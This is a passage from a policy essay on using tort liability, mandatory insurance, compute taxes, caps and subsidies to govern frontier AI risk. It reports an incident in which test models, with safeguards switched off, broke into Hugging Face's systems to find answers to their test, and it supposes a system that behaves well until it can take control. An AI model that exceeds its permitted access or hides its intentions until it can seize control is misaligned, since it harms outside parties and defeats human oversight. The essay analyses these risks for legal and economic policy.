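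Weil's reply is to collect the money earlier. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, a sum on top of the victim's compensation, to cover the risk the developer took. The formula is in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

*S* is the punitive award to one victim. *N* is the expected harm for which damages would be too large to collect, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. *CP* is the victim's own loss, and *CT* is the total collectable loss the company should have expected. *EP* measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and *EA* is the average of that measure across all victims. For example, *EP* is 1 if precautions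 that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%.

Suppose *N* is $1 billion and two victims each lose $10 million, for a total equal to the loss the company should have expected. If *EP* is 1 for the first victim and 0.2 for the second, the first gets about $833 million and the second about $167 million. Without weighting by *EP*, a company could save money by preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem and wants courts to treat the weighting as very important.

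The formula would give the company far too little reason to be careful if a court estimated *CT* from the harm the system actually did, which Weil suggests as one option. If the accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the company should have expected a loss of $2 million, not $20 million. Using the expected loss, the formula produces $10 billion in punitive damages after an accident, and 10% of that is $1 billion, exactly the risk the company created. Using the actual harm, the total award would be $1 billion, and the company would expect to pay only $100 million.

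Even small chances of extinction produce huge damages awards. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected cost of $80 billion. At one in 80,000, the expected cost reaches $1 trillion, which is all that the company in the example above could pay. Many people who want a ban think the risk is far higher, and no company could pay the damages they would calculate.

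The scheme also depends on warnings from near misses. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that it would not work very well if developers expected near misses to be rare. A system capable of taking control might behave perfectly until it was ready to do so, in which case its developer would never face a jury.

### What Hugging Face could win

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have owed compensation even if it had hired and supervised that person carefully. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, explains that this rule does not cover AI agents, which are neither employees nor legal persons. Employers are not usually liable for an employee who is pursuing a private grudge, so even if the rule were extended to AI agents, a company might escape liability for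 a model that pursued a goal of its own, the kind of failure that people who fear superintelligence worry about most.

Hugging Face would therefore have to prove that OpenAI was negligent. It could point to the safeguards OpenAI had switched off. OpenAI could answer that the test required switching them off, and that it could not have foreseen how the models would escape. Most of the evidence about what a careful laboratory would have done is in OpenAI's files.

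Courts could make this easier. Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, proposes that when a model behaves much like a criminal, the victim should be able to go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. Weil and Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would go further and apply strict liability, the rule for blasting and keeping wild animals, under which people pay for the harm however careful they were. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026). But he expects later victims to find it easier to show that a developer should have seen such an escape coming, because they can cite the July break-in (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*).

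The actual damage seems modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials. The company then rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and called in outside investigators, but the disclosure gives no cost. Hugging Face later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to help build defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, so that figure does not measure its loss.

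Suppose the loss was $5 million and Hugging Face was the only victim. Suppose also that the same models could have attacked power grids or hospitals and done $1 trillion of harm. Weil's formula then gives these awards:

| Chance of the $1 trillion harm | Punitive damages | Compared with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | 0.2 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 2 times |
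| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 20 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 200 times |

Nobody knows which row is right. The models looked only for answers to their test, which suggests the risk was low, but Weil replies that their narrow goal was the only barrier that held. Each side would hire experts, and the jury would choose a number. Weil thinks juries need not be accurate as long as they do not lean consistently one way. Their errors might cancel out over hundreds of trials, but there may be only two or three, and a single wrong verdict could ruin a company or let it off.

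American law would also restrict Weil's scheme. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which would be harder to prove than negligence. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so Hugging Face could probably not get much more than $45 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, and nearly all the potential victims in Weil's scheme are such people. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to adopt the scheme, but a statute could not override these constitutional limits.

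Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, ruled out legal action for the time being and asked lawmakers to update the law. The company works with OpenAI, which has given it special access to OpenAI's models, and may gain more from cooperation than from a trial. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so a state may still bring a case.

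### Insurance and the nuclear example

A company that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Full insurance would cost at least $100 million, but without it the start-up expects to lose only $10 million. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance before a company trains or deploys an advanced system. An insurer that doubted the company's precautions could charge more or refuse to cover it. If every insurer refused, the project could not legally go ahead, so the law would in effect let insurers decide which projects to ban.

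Insurance policies cover at most around $10 billion, Weil told Filan, which at $10 million a life would cover about 1,000 deaths. An insurer with a $10 billion policy loses the same amount whether the accident costs $10 billion or ends civilisation. It will therefore pay for inspections that make accidents less frequent, but it gains nothing from a precaution that only stops a $10 billion accident from becoming a catastrophe.

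Some insurers are already withdrawing cover for harm from AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. After the July break-in, the law firm Vorys advised companies to look for gaps in their cyber, professional and directors' insurance. If exclusions spread, compulsory insurance would limit research much more tightly than its supporters may intend.

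Congress faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power in the 1950s. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear plant has to buy the most private cover available, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million for each reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that. Because each would pay for the others' mistakes, they have a reason to watch one another, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 they set up an institute that inspects every plant. But Congress passed the Act to get reactors built, and the cap spares operators the cost of the worst accidents, which are the most important risk for AGI.

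Oxford Faculty of Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI developers would share any damages that one of them could not pay. Riskier firms would owe more, with compute and AI revenue as rough measures of risk. If five developers each had to contribute up to $50 billion, the scheme could raise $250 billion. That would cover most accidents after which the courts could still function, but only 2.5% of a $10 trillion harm. The scheme might be more useful for its effect on the race between developers, since each could lose money if a rival neglected safety.

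### Aguirre's combination of caps and liability

Anthony Aguirre, whose rule for powerful general systems Marcus preferred to a permanent ban, would combine liability with caps on compute. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP a second. The training cap is a thousand times MIRI's.

Below the cap, a developer's liability would depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent its system is. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts but does nothing else. Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are strong in all three properties, and would make everyone responsible for such a system strictly liable. A victim could collect full damages from any of them, including a cloud company that hosted the model. Executives would be personally liable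 for gross negligence.

A developer could return to ordinary negligence rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, used much less compute than the cap, or is safe and controllable. The same criteria would determine how strictly the system is regulated.

| System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in one property | No requirement | Possibly a safety case |
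| Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Proof that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| Above either compute limit | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Unlike a ban, the liability scheme gives companies a reason to build other kinds of AI. A company could sell a highly capable chemistry model that cannot act on its own and face no more liability than it does now. It would also profit from research that made a general system provably controllable.

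The boundaries are less secure than they look. Customers can often turn a passive model into an agent by connecting it to other software, which Aguirre tries to address with a test of whether a model would stay passive after modest changes. A model counts as weak if it performs below human experts on the tasks "for which it is intended", so a developer might choose intended tasks that make its model count as weak. Sharing liability among several companies would not solve the problem of paying for a catastrophe either. Weil estimates that it raises the largest collectable sum by less than a factor of ten.

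Aguirre does not expect liability to prevent catastrophes by itself. It is attractive because it could be introduced quickly. Developers are already liable for some harm, and legislators could make the rules stricter before anyone had worked out detailed safety standards. The scheme would also let a judge order a dangerous project to stop before anyone was hurt.

### Bills and lawsuits so far

One Senate bill from 2025 would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act would let individuals, state attorneys general and the U.S. Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings, according to Stone (2026) in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by professionals, such as doctors, who use their products, if the developers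 publish enough about how their models work. Neither bill appears to have become law.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York would make developers pay for some harms regardless of the precautions they took. A developer would be liable if its AI system did something that would be a tort for a human, and neither the user nor a company that adapted the system was at fault. Under such a rule, OpenAI would owe Hugging Face compensation no matter how carefully it ran the test.

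Most lawsuits so far are about chatbots. By August 2026 OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and "dangerous public nuisance", according to Axios. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a Florida pastor blames a pulmonary embolism on ChatGPT's bad medical advice. In another, a father alleges that Google's Gemini coached his son through violent "missions" that ended with the son's suicide.

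Free speech is a possible defence in these cases. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after two readers of its mushroom encyclopedia ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. But a federal court in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies over her son's suicide because her claims concerned the chatbot's design, such as its lack of age checks (Moody's, *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*). A company whose model breaks into a server would have a much weaker claim that the model was expressing an idea.

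All these suits concern products that companies have released. Since no one has yet sued over the security of an unreleased model, the suits may lead companies to spend less on that than on preventing bad medical advice, which people do sue over. The EU's new product liability directive has a similar limit. From 9 December 2026 it will make compensation for defective software easier to claim, but only for products that someone has put on the market.

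### What liability reaches inside a laboratory

Negligence law applies whether or not a developer has released its system. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung point out in Lawfare that a developer may have to pay if it carelessly develops or stores a system that then injures someone or damages property. OpenAI could therefore have been liable for what its unreleased July prototype did. The three writers nevertheless see tort law as a way to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the harm developers impose on other people.

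A liability claim still requires someone who has been harmed. If a model almost escapes and an engineer stops it, nobody outside the laboratory has a loss to sue for, and probably nobody outside finds out. A laboratory could therefore run the same risky test many times and pay nothing until one caused harm.

Liability also gives companies a reason to learn less about the risks of their systems, or at least to write less down. A memo estimating the chance of an escape at one in a thousand would help a victim prove recklessness and win a large award. Weil's formula reduces this incentive by counting what a company should have known as well as what it knew, but a plaintiff would find it harder to prove a risk that nobody had studied. OpenAI published a detailed account of the July break-in when it had little reason to expect a lawsuit. A company facing a billion-dollar award might have stayed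 silent, and Hugging Face might never have learned whose models were responsible.

Weil would cover the period before release by requiring insurance as soon as a company starts using a model internally, or even earlier in development. The company would then have to show an insurer how it contains the model while there is still time to change the plan. A near miss could raise the company's premium even without a lawsuit, if the law also required the company to report near misses.

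## Taxing development instead of forbidding it

An insurance premium makes a developer pay for a risk before it harms anyone. A government can do the same with a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on other people. If a training run would earn $300 million and impose an expected harm of $500 million on others, a $500 million tax stops it. A run that would earn $2 billion and do the same expected harm still goes ahead. Officials can set the tax without knowing what either run is worth to its developer.

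Unlike liability, a corrective tax can charge a company in advance for a harm it could never pay for. The $1 trillion company in the earlier example would owe the full expected cost of its risk, $100 billion, before it started.

Compute is convenient to tax because officials can count it. The options listed in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) include taxes on the FLOPs each company uses and on data centres' electricity and carbon emissions. But under a FLOP tax, the same rate applies to a chemistry model and a general agent, although the agent is probably more dangerous.

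### The price that would stop a training run

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1 billion, or $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the finished model is worth $10 billion to its developer, the developer gains $9 billion. A tax on compute would stop the run only if it exceeded $9 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, nine times the cost of the compute itself. At a rate of $5, the developer would still train the model, pay $5 billion in tax and keep $4 billion.

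The developer might instead train a smaller model. If half the compute would produce a model worth $9 billion, the smaller run becomes more profitable once the tax passes $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, but only a tax above $17 would stop that run too. A modest tax can therefore shrink training runs without stopping them. If better methods cut the compute for the $10 billion model to a third, the tax needed to stop it also rises, from $9 to $29.

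A race raises it much further. In the table, the run also adds ten percentage points to the developer's chance of winning a prize, such as control of the market for automated research.

| Prize for winning the race | Value of the run | Tax needed to stop it, per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $9 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | $19 |
| $1 trillion | $110 billion | $109 |
| $10 trillion | $1.01 trillion | $1,009 |

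With a $1 trillion prize, a tax slightly too low to stop the developer would cost it almost $109 billion for one run. That is about a seventh of what Goldman Sachs projected the largest American cloud companies would spend in 2026. A developer that couldn't borrow that much would have to stop even if it believed in the prize, so a lower tax might be enough to stop development when investors are sceptical.

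The harm could justify a tax this high. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of $340 billion. Spread over 10²⁷ FLOP, that is a tax of $340 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would stop the run even with a $1 trillion prize. If the chance is one in a million, the correct tax is only $3.40, and the run goes ahead with no race. Nobody can measure the risk of a training run well enough to choose between these rates.

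A tax that covers only the danger may also leave part of the race in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories progressing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this scenario, which is not a forecast, racing laboratories take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute they use for research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%.

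The laboratories race partly because each bears only some of the danger it creates, and partly because each wants to win. A tax on the danger each poses to its rivals would remove only the first motive. Gan's figures imply that this would close 60–70% of the gap between the two outcomes, leaving a risk of roughly 25–33%. To close the rest, the tax would also have to cancel the advantage of arriving first.

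### Setting a price or a quantity

If a government knew exactly how developers would respond, it could get the same result from a tax as from a cap. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government is unsure of the costs.

For AI, the quantity to control is restraint, meaning the compute that developers give up. A cap fixes the amount of restraint whatever it costs. Under a tax, developers give up runs until the next one would cost them more than the tax, so they give up fewer if restraint proves expensive. The advantage of the tax over the cap is

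*s² × (B″ + C″) ÷ (2 × C″²)*

The uncertainty about costs, *s²*, is the average squared error in the government's estimate of the marginal cost of restraint, which is the cost of giving up one more run. *C″* is how steeply that marginal cost rises as developers give up more runs. *B″* is the slope of the marginal benefit, which is the harm prevented by giving up one more run. This slope is negative because each further cut prevents less harm. The tax is better than the cap if marginal cost changes more steeply than marginal benefit, and worse if it changes less steeply.

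Suppose the government wants developers to give up ten runs of 10²⁷ FLOP a year. It expects that, at that level, giving up one more run would cost $20 billion and prevent $20 billion of harm, so it either orders the ten-run cut or sets a tax of $20 billion a run. The marginal cost rises by $2 billion with each run given up, so *C″* is 2. The government's estimate of the marginal cost could be $4 billion too high or too low, which makes *s²* 16. If the marginal cost turns out to be $4 billion higher than estimated, developers who face the tax give up eight runs instead of ten.

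| | Benefit changes slowly (*B″* = −0.5) | Benefit changes fast (*B″* = −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost that developers avoid | $44 billion | $44 billion |
| Extra harm to the public | $41 billion | $52 billion |
| Advantage of the tax | $3 billion | −$8 billion |

The tax is better in the first case because it spares developers the most expensive cuts and the public loses little. The cap is better in the second because the two extra runs do more harm than they are worth. If costs turn out $4 billion lower, developers give up twelve runs and the advantages are the same.

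Two features of frontier AI favour a cap over a tax. When the marginal cost of restraint is nearly flat, a small mistake in the tax has a large effect. The all-or-nothing run is an extreme example, since a tax of $8.90 would not stop it and a tax of $9.10 would. Weitzman also found that taxes do better with many independent producers, because those who can cut back most cheaply do most of the cutting. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they use similar methods, so a tax has less of this advantage.

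### A danger that starts at an unknown point

If developers could safely carry out 50 large runs a year but the 51st would cause a catastrophe, the benefit of restraint would change abruptly at that point. The government should then use a cap, because a tax might allow two runs too many. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Too few would mean disaster and any extra would be useless, so it makes more sense to order that number than to offer a price and see how many are supplied.

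The argument for a cap is weaker if nobody knows where the danger starts. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 runs, and crossing it would cost $2 trillion. Each extra run then adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, an expected cost of $20 billion. The marginal benefit of restraint is therefore constant, so *B″* is zero and the tax in the example beats the cap by $4 billion. With a narrower range, such as 49 to 51 runs, the cap would still be better.

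But AI that is more useful than the government expected is probably also more dangerous. Developers facing a tax would then hold back least when restraint prevented the most harm, because that is also when restraint would cost the most. If the harm from each run rises and falls by the same $4 billion as the cost of giving it up, the cap does better than the tax by $4 billion even though *B″* is zero. Weitzman allows for this in a footnote, and also suggests that planners unsure of both slopes will often prefer quantity limits because such limits avoid the worst mistakes. That advice seems the better guide for a danger that nobody could reverse.

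Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that each country can still use the original formula to choose between setting a price and setting a quantity when several countries act strategically. The result assumes that each country's uncertainties are independent. For AI they probably aren't, because a discovery in one country soon changes costs and dangers in the others.

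Regulators could also try to limit the risk directly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares such a limit with rules that fix how a laboratory divides its compute. Fixed shares make the timetable predictable but leave the risk uncertain, whereas a ceiling on monthly risk leaves the delay uncertain. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without new safety research. A laboratory that devoted all its compute to safety would need at least 17 months to bring the risk under the ceiling. If safety research were half as productive, this would take 34 months, longer than the 30 months allowed for the whole project.

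### Models of growth and danger

Economists have also modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In the main example in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), the technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would come after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology at that point could not switch back. Gradual adoption is best because each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

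In the model, the best plan takes about 40 years to introduce the new technology everywhere if it raises growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. A more powerful technology should spread more slowly because its misuse would do more damage.

Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage, and Acemoglu and Lensman derive the tax that would correct this. If a disaster would do damage worth three times an industry's output, and firms would bear a third of it, their formula gives an initial tax of about 71% of output with the slower-growing technology. With the faster-growing one, it gives 500%, which would work as a ban.

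A single tax rate for every industry cannot change the order in which industries adopt a new technology. Using it to spread disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would pay the tax and adopt early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that forbidding the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk is lower can help, and that combining this with a tax is better still.

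Their model supports slower adoption more than slower research. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate no matter how few industries use it, and people learn about the danger by waiting. If people can learn only by building and testing systems, delay is less useful.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In one version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of killing everyone. If people value every doubling of their income equally, they should use AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money matters much less to them as they get richer, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not use it in either case.

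People would accept more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. In a second version of the model, people for whom extra wealth soon loses its value would accept a one-off extinction risk of about 5% in exchange for 10% growth, but 29% if AI also halved the death rate. Jones made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off, so policymakers cannot use these results to set a tax rate. The results still show that people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether to stop AI development.

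Jones (2025) assumes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that companies will develop AI. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. According to Gilson (2026), Jones has suggested a tax on GPUs, the chips used for AI, to pay for safety research, and considers 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, a reasonable minimum. A tax that raised this much would equal about 40% of the cloud companies' projected spending for 2026, so it would probably also slow AI development.

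Expensive compute could make AI less safe, however. In the model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, identical developers divide their compute between performance and safety, and a higher price makes them buy less for both. The price rise reduces the risk of disaster only if

*θ > α ÷ β*

Here *α* measures how well safety improves with more compute, *β* does the same for performance, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster are 9 to 1, and a tax leads it to cut its compute for both safety and performance to a quarter. The odds rise to 18 to 1 if *θ* is 2, but fall to about 6 to 1 if *θ* is 0.5. There seems to be no good estimate of *θ* for frontier AI.

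A government could exempt safety research from the tax, but developers would then label as much of their work as they could "safety research". Jensen and colleagues also assume that developers cannot quit the race, so their model leaves out the main purpose of a very high tax, which is to make developers quit.

Another problem is that developers may underestimate the risk. Suppose a run has an expected harm of $10 billion, $4 billion of which would fall on the developer. A tax of $6 billion covers the rest. But a developer that thinks the risk is a tenth as large counts its own share as $0.4 billion, so it goes ahead with a run that would earn $8 billion. Raising the tax to $9.6 billion would stop it, but would also make a more cautious developer abandon a run worth $12 billion.

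Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that corrective taxes fall short because regulators cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a controlled trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. Their rule applies to release and would not limit research inside a laboratory.

### Taxing what the winner gets

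A government could tax the winner's reward instead of everyone's compute. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the race as a contest in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. It recommends that governments tax AI to reduce the winner's reward, and buy AI systems on terms that encourage teams to cooperate.

In a standard contest of this kind between two equal teams, their combined spending equals the prize on average. If the prize is $100 billion, a 40% tax on the winnings would cut their spending to $60 billion. But if both teams can deduct their research costs from taxable profits, each dollar of research costs them 60 cents, and they would again spend $100 billion. An ordinary profits tax may therefore raise a lot of money without slowing the race.

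The largest American proposal, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would tax ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026, three months before the bill to ban superintelligence. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to companies with $200 million in annual AI sales, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*.

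The tax itself gives these companies little reason to slow down. Before the tax, private shareholders bear the full $1 billion cost of a run and receive the full $10 billion it is worth, for a gain of $9 billion. After the tax, they bear half the cost and receive half the value, so they still gain $4.5 billion.

The fund's votes could matter more than the tax. A commission of seven people, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the shares to block decisions that hurt the public. Sanders wants Americans to be able to "slow it down", and a commission that agreed could try to stop a dangerous project before release. But the fund could also pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year. If a slowdown halved the companies' value, each person might lose about $500 a year, which would give voters a new reason to oppose slowing down.

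The tax might deter new companies more than established ones. Suppose investors are considering putting $1 billion into a start-up with a 10% chance of becoming worth $15 billion. Their expected return is $1.5 billion, but if they expect the government to take half the stock of a successful company, it drops to $750 million, which is less than they would invest. The tax would then protect established companies from competition. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the tax to drive AI companies abroad, which would reduce American control over research without necessarily reducing the amount of research.

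### Taxes on use, electricity and chips

Other proposals would tax the use of AI. A token tax, which *AI Cap-and-Trade* attributes to the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, would apply to the pieces of text that models generate for customers. It would make selling AI less profitable, leaving less money for research. But a company would pay nothing when it used its own models to automate research, and it might move chips from serving customers to training. A token tax meant to slow development would therefore have to cover internal use too.

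Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that Virginia's legislators have approved what seems to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also report that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centres' energy use into account, and that Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. These measures could compensate people for higher bills or lost jobs, but they would have to be far larger to slow frontier research.

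An H100 and its cooling draw about one kilowatt, so an electricity tax of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 10 cents to the $2 price of renting one for an hour. Matching a charge of $9 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would require a tax of about $16 per kilowatt-hour, roughly a hundred times the usual American price of electricity.

A tax on chips would have a similar problem. An H100 working at half its capacity for four years performs about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so the equivalent tax would be about $570,000 on a chip that cost about $31,000 in 2025. Hospitals and customer service companies would pay it too, because the tax would apply whether a chip was used for training or for ordinary use.

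Taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass them through budget reconciliation, a procedure that a filibuster cannot block. But senators can strike a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its purpose. A tax designed to stop every large training run would raise almost no money, so its opponents could argue that it was really a regulation. The president could also veto the bill.

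### Paying for narrower systems

Governments could also pay companies to build safer kinds of AI, such as a model that designs drugs but cannot do AI research. Five governments and the Gates Foundation used a similar incentive in 2009, when they committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, which gave manufacturers a reason to supply them.

A similar commitment would probably produce useful narrow models, but it would slow work on general ones only if engineers or chips were scarce. A company that can earn $9 billion from a general model and $3 billion from a narrow one will build both if it can. If it has enough chips for only one, a subsidy of more than $6 billion for the narrow model will change its choice. If the general model also offers a 10% chance of earning $1 trillion, the subsidy would have to exceed $106 billion. Governments could pay only companies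 that agreed not to train general models, but they would then have to define "general" and inspect the companies, much as they would under a ban.

Subsidising one developer is riskier. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy could bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals could no longer compete and the favoured developer could concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy sometimes increased the danger. The government would also create a monopoly over the technology it was worried about.

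Paying laboratories to publish their discoveries could reduce the reward for winning the race without choosing a winner. In Gan's model of the race, laboratories that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the pace a common rule would set, because none of them can get ahead. Real laboratories would probably keep their best ideas secret, and foreign competitors could read whatever they published.

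### Companies that profit from the rule, and prizes that outweigh it

The best argument that a tax can outlast a ban is that some companies would profit from keeping the tax. A developer that could train good models with little compute would pay less tax than its rivals, and repeal would end that advantage and reduce government revenue. Under a ban, every company that wants to build the forbidden system gains from repeal. A tax also rewards developers for each further cut in compute, whereas a developer already below a cap avoids no further penalty by using less.

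Carbon taxes do not always last. Sweden has had one since 1991, but Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after it took effect. Bans can also last. Dozens of countries still forbid pregnancies with edited embryos, although few companies profit from the ban. A compute tax would cost some of the world's richest companies billions of dollars a year, and they could spend part of that sum lobbying against it.

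The argument that no feasible tax is high enough to deter developers depends on how much they expect to gain. If they think superintelligence could do most human work, $10 trillion is a conservative guess at the prize, and the tax needed to stop one run in the earlier example is about $1 trillion. No company could pay that, so the tax would in effect be a ban. A tax that companies could afford would mostly stop the poorer and more cautious ones.

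A tax would be no easier to enforce than a ban. At $9 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a developer that hid a 10²⁷ FLOP run would avoid a $9 billion bill, so tax officials would need to find secret data centres just as treaty inspectors would. Foreign developers would not pay unless their own governments imposed the tax. The tax also would not restrain a government's own laboratory, because the state would be paying itself.
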